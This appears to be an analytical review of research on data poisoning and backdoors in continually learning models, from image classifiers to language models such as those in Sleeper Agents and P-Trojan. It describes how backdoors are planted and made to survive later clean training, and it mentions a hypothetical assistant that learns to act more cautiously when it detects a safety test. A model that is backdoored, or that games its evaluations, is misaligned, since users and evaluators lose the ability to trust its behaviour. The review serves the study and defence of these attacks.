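p_c is the share of replayed examples that the attacker takes from class c, and p⁰ is the normal mix. u_c uses the network's recent losses on class c to estimate how much harm comes from replaying more of it. D measures the distance between the two mixes, and δ is the largest distance the company tolerates. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If ten classes normally have 10% each and δ is 0.1, the attacker can drop one class from replay and double another. A second version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shifts the mix more smoothly and keeps every class in it.

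Sharshar and colleagues tested both versions on four replay methods and four image datasets, with five runs each. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of basic replay fell from 50.4% to 29.3% with the smoother version and 25.1% with the other. The accuracy of ER-ACE, the most accurate of the four, fell from 65.2% to 34.2% and 32.3%, respectively.

It is less clear why the attack works so well. Its formula uses the whole allowance whenever the constraint matters. Yet in the total variation tests with basic replay on CIFAR-10, 95% of the batches reportedly used no more than 5% of the allowance, a shift of half a percentage point. With 50 replayed examples per batch, moving just one to another class would shift the mix by two points. If the reported distances are right, the class mix hardly changed, and the damage must have come from which examples the attacker chose within each class, which an audit that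 counts classes would never detect.

The loss of accuracy is well documented, but the ablation tests, in which Sharshar and colleagues switched off parts of the attack, do not establish its cause. Prioritizing high-loss examples without the constraint raised ER-ACE's accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6%. Applying the constraint without prioritizing any examples lowered it to 45.1%, although the paper's formula implies that this should have changed nothing.

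An insider could also use the same access to strengthen a backdoor. Replaying a poisoned photograph at every opportunity would raise its exposure count far above the 90 in the earlier example, and the insider could do this while keeping the class mix normal. Sharshar and colleagues did not test this. Their attack has no effect on methods that keep no examples.

### Weight penalties

Elastic weight consolidation gives each weight an importance score, F_i, which it calculates from the old task's data. If some of those data are poisoned, the score is an average of two parts:

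F_i = (1 − ε) F_i(clean) + ε F_i(triggered)

where ε is the poison rate of the data used for the calculation. Suppose ε is 1% and one weight matters only for recognising the trigger, with a score of 8 on triggered images and 0 on clean ones. Its overall score is 0.08. With λ set to 1, later training can move that weight by 0.5 at a cost of only 0.01, so the penalty hardly protects it. A weight with a score of 8 on clean images has an overall score of at least 7.92, and the same move costs about 1.

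By this reasoning, a penalty protects a backdoor mainly when the backdoor relies on weights that the clean task also needs, because the poisoned examples add little to the score unless there are many of them. This would explain why a simple trigger can fade under a penalty while the latent attack by Guo and colleagues, which ties the trigger to important neurons, survives.

This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment in these studies tests it separately. A direct test would be to poison the first task, calculate the scores once with the poisoned examples and once without them, and compare how quickly the backdoor fades. Umer and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of elastic weight consolidation to the way it retains information from task to task, but their experiments don't show this either. They poisoned later tasks to damage the first one. When they poisoned only the last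 task, no training followed, so the penalty could not preserve the backdoor.

The nearest evidence is how far weights move between tasks. On Split MNIST, Guo and colleagues found that weights changed by an average of 3.93 with elastic weight consolidation, a penalty method, and 9.52 with A-GEM, a replay method. Penalty methods should therefore preserve a backdoor better. Yet with the smaller of their two networks, the latent attack's average success rate was 90.6% for penalty methods and 90.7% for replay methods.

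However, Guo and colleagues had adjusted the attack to compensate for weights moving more under replay, tying the trigger to 90% of the most important neurons under replay methods and 70% under penalty methods. The equal success rates therefore show that an attacker who controls a task's training can adapt to either family, but not whether a fixed backdoor would last equally long under both.

Penalties on outputs, such as the one in "learning without forgetting", work differently. While the network trains on June's photographs, the penalty keeps its answers to them close to the May model's. If none of those photographs contains the trigger, the penalty never applies to triggered images, and the backdoor can fade. This fits the fading that Guo and colleagues observed with that method. But if the supplier slips a few triggered photographs into June's delivery, the May model's answers to them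 will include the attacker's label, and the penalty will help preserve the backdoor.

### Prompts added to a frozen model

Prompt-based methods train prompts for a frozen network and keep no old examples, so they appeal to companies that aren't allowed to store their suppliers' data. In L2P, the first such method, the company trains a pool of prompts, each with a key. The frozen network turns an incoming image into a list of numbers, and the system adds the prompts whose keys are most similar to that list. These prompts help the network choose the right class.

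The attack by Nguyen and colleagues exploits the selection step. The attacker designs the trigger so that any image containing it causes the model to select prompts that lead to the attacker's class. The attacker alternates between updating the substitute model's prompts and adjusting the trigger, to prepare the trigger for a model that keeps changing. In one attacked model, triggered images were consistently most similar to a prompt that clean images matched least.

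A trigger designed in this way might fool even a model that never trained on poisoned data. It would then be an evasion attack, and its success would not show what the learner retains. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested their triggers on clean models. With the usual loss function, the triggers fooled these models between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the method and the number of tasks. The team then switched to a loss that raises the score of the attacker's class without pushing the others down, and the rate fell to 0%. The success rates below come from triggers designed with the second loss, so they reflect poisoning.

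The attacker's class was in the first task, and the attacker again altered at most 25 images. The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet-R after 5, 10 and 20 tasks, and the attacked model's accuracy on clean images after 20 tasks, all in percent.

| Method | Success, 5 tasks | Success, 10 tasks | Success, 20 tasks | Clean accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76 | 99.56 | 98.24 | 60.51 |
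| L2P-PGP | 99.33 | 99.36 | 98.84 | 60.74 |
| DualPrompt | 99.57 | 99.26 | 96.17 | 66.04 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.83 | 99.17 | 97.01 | 66.32 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65 | 94.66 | 93.79 | 70.93 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.16 | 96.55 | 71.27 | 70.86 |

The attack lowered clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Its success rate declined for every method between 5 and 20 tasks, only slightly for most but to 71% for CODA-Prompt. Nguyen and colleagues explain that CODA-Prompt combines all the prompts in the pool with different weights instead of selecting a few, so clean prompts still influence the answer to a triggered image. Another possible reason is that their substitute trains its prompts the same way as L2P, and the trigger may transfer less well to methods that work differently.

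Prompts don't preserve every backdoor. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Nguyen and colleagues' attack on L2P succeeded almost 100% of the time. Without the alternating training and the changed loss, it succeeded only 14% or 35% of the time, depending on the images used for the substitute. A supplier who just put a sticker on 25 road signs would probably do no better, but one who knew that the company used prompts and could build a substitute would be a serious threat. The company would also have no old photographs to inspect afterwards.

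### Contrastive and Internet-of-Things learners

Two papers from 2026 claim that continual learning makes backdoors especially durable in the Internet of Things, the sensors and other connected devices in factories, homes and vehicles. These devices often run for years on models that nobody retrains from scratch.

Tim and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, are concerned with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar inputs similar internal representations and to keep dissimilar ones apart. A continual version minimises

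L = L_contrastive(D_t ∪ M) + λ L_distill

where D_t is the new data, M is a store of old examples and L_distill penalises changes in how the old representations relate to one another. If an attacker gets triggered sensor readings represented among the normal ones, the first term pulls them together again at every replay, and the second preserves the arrangement. Later tasks build on the same representations and could inherit the fault. Tim and Kuniyilh conclude that replay amplifies backdoors more strongly in contrastive learners than in ordinary continual learners.

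Tim and Kuniyilh report no experiments, and the risk ratings in their comparison of different kinds of learning, such as "moderate" and "high", are their own judgements. The mechanism is plausible when the company trains with labels, because a false label trains the network to group triggered readings with normal ones. It is less convincing without labels, because the network then usually learns to group two altered versions of the same reading. This does not train it to place a triggered reading among normal ones unless the attacker can influence which readings are paired. Tim and Kuniyilh list the conditions under which a backdoor fades on its own as an open question.

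There is one measured result on a contrastive learner, but it concerns forgetting. Sharshar and colleagues attacked supervised contrastive replay and three other methods. The smoother version of their attack lowered the contrastive method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 28.5 points, compared with 21.1 for basic replay and about 31 for each of the other two.

*Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, 2026), the other paper, does include an experiment. It attacks a network-traffic detector trained with Synaptic Intelligence, a penalty method that scores each weight by how much it contributed during training. The attacker controls some devices and can see the loss on each training example. A second network learns to add a trigger to normal traffic so that the importance scores develop as they would with clean data. Attack traffic that carries the trigger should then pass as normal.

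With the trigger on 20% of the normal training traffic, the detector's F1-score on clean data was 0.93 (the paper's text gives 0.91), compared with 0.94 without the attack. On triggered attack traffic, the score was about 0.7. This is a weaker result than it may seem, because a detector with that score and no false alarms would still catch more than half of the triggered attacks. The poison rate is also high, and clean performance was worse at lower rates, with a score of 0.87 at 5%.

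Salish and Kuniyilh argue that replay, penalties and shared representations all amplify backdoors, but their experiment tests none of these claims. Their attack on a detector trained with one penalty method was moderately effective. They did not compare this detector with one trained without the penalty, and they did not train it on clean tasks after the attack, so whether the attack persists is unknown.

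### Does a better memory mean a more durable backdoor?

If preventing forgetting also protected the poison, the learners that perform best on old tasks would be the most vulnerable. *BadGCL* derives an upper limit that gives some support to this, but only for a backdoor that the attacker has aligned with the clean task, and only while the weights stay stable. The prompt-based methods show the opposite pattern. L2P had the lowest clean accuracy after 20 tasks and one of the highest attack success rates, while CODA-Prompt was ten points more accurate and had the lowest attack success rate.

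Results for replay methods don't fit a simple rule either. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* compares several of them under the *BadNets* attack. All four methods in the table store old examples. DER and DER++ also store the network's earlier outputs for those examples, ER-ACE limits how much new data can disturb old classes, and GEM adjusts updates that would interfere with earlier tasks. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is for models trained without an attack.

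| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 95.86 | 13.07 | 42.97 | 45.08 |
| DER++ | 93.75 | 33.59 | 39.81 | 40.66 |
| ER-ACE | 95.48 | 52.10 | 58.99 | 0.84 |
| GEM | 95.89 | 47.22 | 75.85 | 2.45 |

On CIFAR-10, attack success rates ranged from 13% to 52% across four methods with nearly the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the two methods that prevented the most forgetting had almost no backdoor, and the two that prevented the least had the strongest. The latent attack, which succeeded at least 82% of the time in tests by Guo and colleagues, succeeded only 9% to 25% of the time on CIFAR-10 with these methods.

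Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs evidently vary a lot. DER++ reached 39.81% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack and 61.78% under the latent attack, and poison is unlikely to have improved accuracy by 22 points. The attacker can also poison every task, so the success rates partly reflect how easily a backdoor can be planted, as well as how long it lasts. A network that misclassifies most images may also give many of them the attacker's label without any trigger. The table is good evidence that vulnerability differs widely among replay methods, but it doesn't reliably show which method is safest.

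A backdoor can outlast most of what the network was supposed to learn. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the smaller network trained with generative replay scored only 22% on permuted MNIST without an attack, but the latent attack succeeded at least 82% of the time. Some of that success may again come from the network's general errors, but good retention probably doesn't explain the backdoor.

Better retention can also hinder the attacker if the network retains clean data, as Pawlak and colleagues found for their attack on accuracy. Against backdoors, clean replay helps mainly when the poison arrives late and targets earlier tasks. Umer and Polikar had to overcome this protection in their attack on generative replay. If the company filled its store with clean photographs in January, September's poison will therefore be less effective against January's signs, as long as nobody tampers with the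 store.

Separate sub-networks can keep poison from spreading, as context-dependent gating did in experiments by Zhong and colleagues. The design in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* gives each task its own component and sends each image to the component whose stored class averages it resembles most. A backdoor in one task's component should then affect only the images sent to that component, unless the trigger also changes where an image is sent.

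Freezing that component preserves the backdoor, but the map company also knows which component to check. If it learns in August that May's delivery contained poison, it can delete May's component and keep the others, although it will need clean photographs to train a replacement.

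## Does the same hold for large language models?

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in stages on different data, so even a newly released model has been trained on a short sequence of tasks. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, in pretraining. Continued pretraining does the same with newer or more specialised text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example requests with good answers, and preference training uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. These last two stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

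The sequence of updates often continues after a model's release. Suppose the map company downloads an open model to sort drivers' comments into praise and complaints, and fine-tunes it on new comments every month. The company controls only this fine-tuning and inherits whatever entered the model earlier.

| Stage | Data | Who could poison it | Clean training that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text from the web | Anyone who can publish or edit web pages | All later stages |
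| Continued pretraining | Newer or specialised text | The same people, or the supplier of a specialised collection | Post-training and users' updates |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with answers | People who write the examples | Preference training and users' updates |
| Preference training | Comparisons of answers | People who judge the answers | Users' updates |
| Users' own fine-tuning | A company's own records | The company's suppliers or customers | The next update |

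### Poison in the pretraining data

Pretraining data are the easiest for an attacker to reach, but the model goes through further training before release. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. Drawing on earlier work, they estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of English Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one open pretraining dataset. In their experiments, the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, cannot choose when the model trains on the poisoned portion, and knows nothing about the later training stages.

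Researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, whose triggers made the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from its instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a particular product or a false fact. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

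Every attack except the one on harmful requests had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. It worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, while the models behaved normally without the trigger, and it still worked when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the pretraining data.

"Measurable" is a weak standard, because the poisoned model only has to differ from an unpoisoned one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks before post-training, when the models did not yet hold conversations, so the results don't show how much of each backdoor post-training removed. The trigger for harmful requests still changed the model's behaviour, but the output was often incoherent instead of harmful. The researchers suggest that their models, which trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn the more complicated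 behaviour.

### A few hundred documents and what later training does

Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, also planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. The 250 documents that were enough to do this contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The lowest rate that clearly worked for Zhang, Rando and colleagues was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens, which is a similar amount. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the dataset, then stating the requirement as a percentage makes a developer with a very large dataset look harder to attack than it is.

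Souly and colleagues studied persistence mainly with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining with poisoned text mixed in. Once the attack worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but three mixtures were too few to establish a pattern. They did not put the models with 250 poisoned documents, which had a different backdoor, through post-training.

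In another test, they added five batches of poisoned text near the end of a pretraining run of about 143,000 batches. During the remaining thousand or so clean steps, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 weakens the backdoor only about as much as going from 10 to 100. The learning rate was also at its lowest, which probably slowed the decay.

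The clean training steps also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. This mostly stopped during clean training, while the real trigger continued to work. Poisoning early can therefore help the attacker, because later training can remove the accidental activations that might have revealed the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened backdoors much more. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. The backdoor's success rate was close to zero after about 100,000 of these. Far fewer examples were enough when they targeted the backdoor's behaviour. A hundred German questions with English answers reduced the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo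 to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought the rate almost to zero in Pythia.

One explanation is that clean training discourages a behaviour mainly where the model would otherwise show it. If a model would normally answer a German question in German, training it on an English answer forces it to change. But a model that produces gibberish only when triggered gets almost no correction from ordinary conversations, however many there are. This would also help explain why, in the experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, post-training removed the backdoor for harmful requests but not the one for gibberish. Neither study tested this explanation, and a defender would need to know what the backdoor does to use the targeted examples.

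The evidence on larger models is less reassuring. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in the larger models. But the researchers planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which gives an attacker far more control than a few hundred web pages would.

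### False claims in continued pretraining

An attacker who wants to change what a model tells everybody may not need a trigger. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied whether repeated false statements in continued pretraining can replace facts a model already knows. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible error, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. They wrote the true and false versions in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts, and trained four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two.

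To measure a model's preference between the two answers to a question x, they calculated

ΔLL = log p(true answer | x) − log p(false answer | x)

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Marseille" 0.1, the difference between their log probabilities is log 6, or about 1.8. The difference becomes negative once "Marseille" is more probable. The researchers also checked the answers the models generated.

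When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. (The paper's abstract gives 55% for poison rates from 50% upwards, which doesn't match these results.) The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models mostly replaced the right answer with the wrong one instead of becoming less certain. The change was often sudden. With only false statements, it became visible after about 1,000 training steps.

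These poison rates are much higher than those in the backdoor experiments, and they are shares of a collection that contained only statements about the 52 facts. A real company's collection would be mostly other text. For a single claim, however, the share of statements about it that are false may matter more. Someone could make 90% of the web's statements about a small firm's safety record or a village's new speed limit false, but could not do this for the capital of France. Churina and colleagues found that specialised facts changed less than common ones under the same training, so false statements about obscure subjects may more easily outnumber true ones but may also be less likely to change what the model has learned.

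The false claims probably needed much higher poisoning rates than a backdoor because they had to compete with true statements, which a rare trigger does not have to do. The study shows that a later task can overwrite earlier knowledge, but it did not test how long the false answers would last under clean updates. The biases in the experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues survived post-training, although that training was not designed to correct them.

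### A backdoor designed to survive users' updates

Cui and colleagues developed P-Trojan for the map company's situation, in which users download a model and fine-tune it. The attacker acts only before release, and the users, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tune only on clean data. *BadGCL* later adapted the attack for graphs.

The backdoor makes the model answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" instead of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. After release, the users first fine-tune the model on clean examples of the task the attacker poisoned, then on mathematics problems and programming exercises. The map company would do something similar if it trained its model on more comments from drivers and then taught it to write database queries.

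The attack tries to make clean training reinforce the backdoor. The attacker looks for trigger words whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the clean task, then trains the model on both clean and poisoned reviews. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree:

s = (g_b · g_c) / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Cui and colleagues measure the gradients at the output of the network's last layer to avoid comparing them over all the model's weights.

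The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the two larger models in the study. BadNets uses a trigger of rare words, while BadEdit changes the model's weights directly. The "release-optimised" attack uses the trigger that works best at release, regardless of how well it works after later training.

| Model | Attack | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
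| Qwen2.5-1.5B | *BadNets* | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Release-optimised | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | *BadNets* | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Release-optimised | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, P-Trojan ended at 99%. Cui and colleagues say the older attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effect, but the results vary more widely. The two attacks that relied on poisoned data without gradient alignment lost 71% to 100% of their success on the models in the table. BadEdit lost almost none on those models, but it worked only about half the time to begin with.

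P-Trojan also worked when the users fine-tuned in the reverse order, and when the attacker poisoned a mathematics task instead of the reviews. But its effects could sometimes be noticed. After the last round of training, the backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. The other two models had no such loss.

### Why gradient similarity is not the whole explanation

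Cui and colleagues compared BadNets with P-Trojan to show that gradient alignment matters. Both attacks started with a 100% success rate. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the success rate fell to 70% for BadNets, which had a gradient similarity of 0.20, but stayed at 100% for P-Trojan, which had a similarity of 0.60. They describe the gradients of BadNets as conflicting with the clean task.

But a gradient similarity of 0.20 is positive, so according to the first-order formula for a clean update, training on the reviews should have strengthened this backdoor slightly. It weakened instead, so similarity alone can't explain which backdoors survive.

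The paper's own theory allows for this. If an update moves the weights by at most Δ, it gives the limit

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − vGΔs

where L_b is the backdoor loss, β limits how sharply that loss can curve, G limits the size of the gradients and v converts between changes in the last layer and changes in the weights. The limit is below the starting loss only if s is greater than βΔ/(2vG). Suppose β and vG are both 1 and the weights move by 0.8, so the threshold is 0.4. With a similarity of 0.20, the loss could rise by up to 0.16, while with 0.60 it would have to fall by at least 0.16. These values are invented, but they show how a small positive similarity can fail to protect a backdoor when the weights move far enough.

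The theory is also a rough approximation. It treats v as the same constant for clean and triggered inputs, but a real network may respond differently to each, so gradients that agree in the last layer can disagree in the weights. The attacker chooses the trigger before planting the backdoor, but the similarity may change during the poisoning and again during the users' training. This comparison also has only two triggers, which may differ in other ways that affect survival. Testing many triggers with a range of similarities would give much stronger evidence.

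### Replay and freezing in P-Trojan

P-Trojan's persistence also depended on how users trained the model. In the results above for the two larger models, users replayed 2,000 clean film reviews while training on mathematics and code. Cui and colleagues tested other training strategies on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives all results in percent.

| Users' training on mathematics and code | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on code |
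|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67 | 81 | 46 |
| All weights, with clean reviews replayed | 100 | 88 | 46 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95 | 10 |

Without replay, the model lost some of its ability to judge reviews, and the backdoor's success fell by a third. Replay and freezing both preserved more of that ability and kept the backdoor fully effective, but with freezing the model learned very little about code.

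This is direct evidence that an anti-forgetting method can protect a backdoor even when it replays no poison. In Umer and Polikar's image experiments, clean examples of an earlier task hindered the attacker. Here the attacker had tied the backdoor to the clean task in advance, so training on that task also preserved the backdoor. Whether clean replay helps or hurts an attacker therefore depends on how the backdoor relates to the data the company replays.

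The attacker in this study is very powerful. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the attacker's fine-tuning set, which is possible for someone who publishes a model but not for someone who contributes a few web pages. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots have. The study shows that a dishonest publisher can make a backdoor survive a few rounds of ordinary fine-tuning in small models, but not that a backdoor planted through web pages would last as well, or that a large model would keep one through years of updates.

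### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can help create a backdoor, even if later training on clean data weakens most simple ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples taught a model little or nothing on their own but created a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind.

In their simplest demonstration of this, they took a network that could already recognise all ten handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a small patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, even though the network trained for the same number of steps and so processed each poisoned image far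 less often. It almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

The clean images also hid the backdoor, because the network labelled ordinary digits correctly and gave the false label only to images with the patch. Without the clean images, it labelled 83.5% of ordinary 0s to 4s as 7, which any test would have revealed.

The effect was even larger in a language model, Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of the model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the same model without the German instruction, written for other users or for no particular user, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the poisoned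 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of deciding what causes what. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so either could account for the unusual behaviour. The task is the more prominent feature, and training tends to attribute the behaviour to it. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone is not responsible, which leaves the trigger. In a simplified model based on regression, the share of the behaviour that the trained model attributes to the trigger is

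L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constant a measures how strongly training is biased against attributing the behaviour to the task, and c measures the same bias for the trigger, with a much smaller than c. The variable q ranges from 0, when the clean data are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, when they match it exactly.

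With the paper's illustrative constants (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 with no clean examples. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

The experiments mostly agree with the formula. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. But the formula doesn't explain every result. With enough poisoned examples, another model learned the backdoor without clean data. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding too many clean ones weakened the backdoor again, roughly when training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example each.

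### Clean updates as a remedy

Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single training run. The map company would normally train on clean comments after the poisoned ones. Their results don't show that this would strengthen a backdoor, and their formula suggests it wouldn't. Clean examples without the trigger can reduce what the model attributes to the task, but they shouldn't change what it attributes to the trigger. If the trigger's share was 0.03 after the poisoned update, it would stay at about 0.03 after the clean one, so a faint backdoor would remain after the obvious misbehaviour disappeared.

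Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, observed something similar in an experiment without an attacker. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions too. They then fine-tuned it on examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After 10,000 examples, the most they tried, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary test questions. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the flawed code, 0.41% were harmful, compared with none from the original model.

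That is about ten answers out of 2,400, so the later training removed nearly all of the problem. Mixing the data was much less effective. A model trained on 20% flawed code and 80% helpful conversation gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time with the code-like format, but almost never without it. The two procedures used different amounts of data, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that training on clean data works better after the bad data than mixed with it.

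Replay blurs this distinction. If the map company stores some of the poisoned comments and trains on them together with each month's clean ones, it recreates the mixture in which Clarke and colleagues saw backdoors emerge. Monthly comments are also the kind of clean data that most resembles the poisoned comments. If the company replays 1,000 of the 5,000 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 matching clean ones, the formula gives a share of about 0.40, compared with 0.03 after an update without replay. Nobody has tested this on a language model, and the formula's constants are only illustrative.

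Inspection has the same problem, because a small model trained only on a suspicious delivery may learn no backdoor, even though the delivery would create one when mixed with the company's other data. A more informative test would train the model on the mixture the company plans to use. It would also include prompts that resemble the suspicious data, because Dubiński and colleagues found the remaining misbehaviour only when their prompts imitated the context of the bad examples.

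## Which systems in use are exposed?

The attacks described so far require weights that carry over from one update to the next and an attacker with access to the data or the model. Companies rarely explain in detail how they train their products, but the systems they do describe learn in roughly three ways.

| How the system learns | Example | What changes, and when | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
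| Periodic retraining, with tests before release | Edit suggestions in the programming assistant Copilot | The weights, at each new version | People who supply the training examples, and makers of the models that generate or filter them |
| Frequent updates from users' behaviour | The coding agent Composer | The weights, up to several times a day | Users |
| Fixed weights with stored memories | The personal agent OpenClaw | Saved text, during any task | The user, and anyone whose emails or web pages the agent reads |

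### Retraining with a check before release

Most large language models belong to the first group. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The released model doesn't learn from its users, but the developer may train the next version on their feedback.

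Copilot's edit suggestions come from a model that predicts the next change a programmer will make. GitHub says it trains dozens of candidate models and evaluates them before a release. Some of the training data come from larger models, and other language models filter out ambiguous or uninformative examples. An attacker could target the original examples, the larger models or the filter. Because the filter is meant to remove unhelpful suggestions, a poisoned example that looks helpful might get through.

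The release GitHub describes also has a new base architecture, so its weights probably did not come from the previous version. In that case, poison could pass from one release to the next only through reused data or the models that produce the data.

### Updates from users' behaviour

The clearest commercial example of continual learning is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests what a programmer might type next in the company's code editor. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trained it on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. The company released new versions throughout the day and collected fresh data from each one.

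Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that writes and edits code by itself. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the updated model and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

Any user whose interactions enter this process has some influence on the weights, but less than the map company's suppliers. A supplier chooses both the photograph and its label, but a Cursor user chooses only the code and the reaction, because the model writes the suggestion. To plant a backdoor through reactions alone, an attacker would need the model to make the harmful suggestion at least occasionally when the trigger is present, so that they could reward it by accepting it.

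Tab's scale also makes the attack harder. An attacker with 1,000 accounts, each sending 1,000 requests a day, would supply 0.25% of Tab's 400 million daily requests. The earlier experiments on language models do not show whether this would be enough, because the attackers in those experiments wrote the poisoned text themselves.

Cursor's tests would probably catch an attack that made Composer noticeably worse, but they would miss a backdoor that left ordinary performance intact, unless a test happened to contain the trigger.

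### When the model changes after the test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety evaluation depends on freezing the model. An evaluator tests a model and reports on its abilities and risks, and the report is useful because people then use that same model. If the model keeps learning after release, the report describes an earlier version than the one people are using.

The argument's example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object to its refusals, mostly with good reason, so it gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

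None of these changes requires an attacker, but an attacker could cause some of them deliberately. For example, a group of users could speed up the second change by posing as security professionals and rewarding the assistant whenever it gave in. This would weaken the assistant generally, and anyone could exploit the weakness without a trigger.

Other safeguards fail for the same reason. Documentation of the model's limits goes out of date, and a version number no longer identifies one fixed set of weights. After an accident, investigators may struggle to tell whether the original training or later learning caused it. An auditor would need ongoing access instead of a single visit. If testing is continuous, the model can learn from the tests, and it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

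The coding assistant is hypothetical, and according to the Oxford article, continual learning at scale has not reached the most advanced models. Cursor updates Composer repeatedly, but each version stays fixed while people use it, so an automated test can examine exactly what Cursor releases. But if every five-hour cycle led to a release, a two-week outside review would describe a model 67 updates old.

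With continual learning, someone could plant a backdoor after the model has been tested, so even a perfect examination of the original model would not have found it. Freezing the weights rules out later updates, but it does not make an existing backdoor easier to find.

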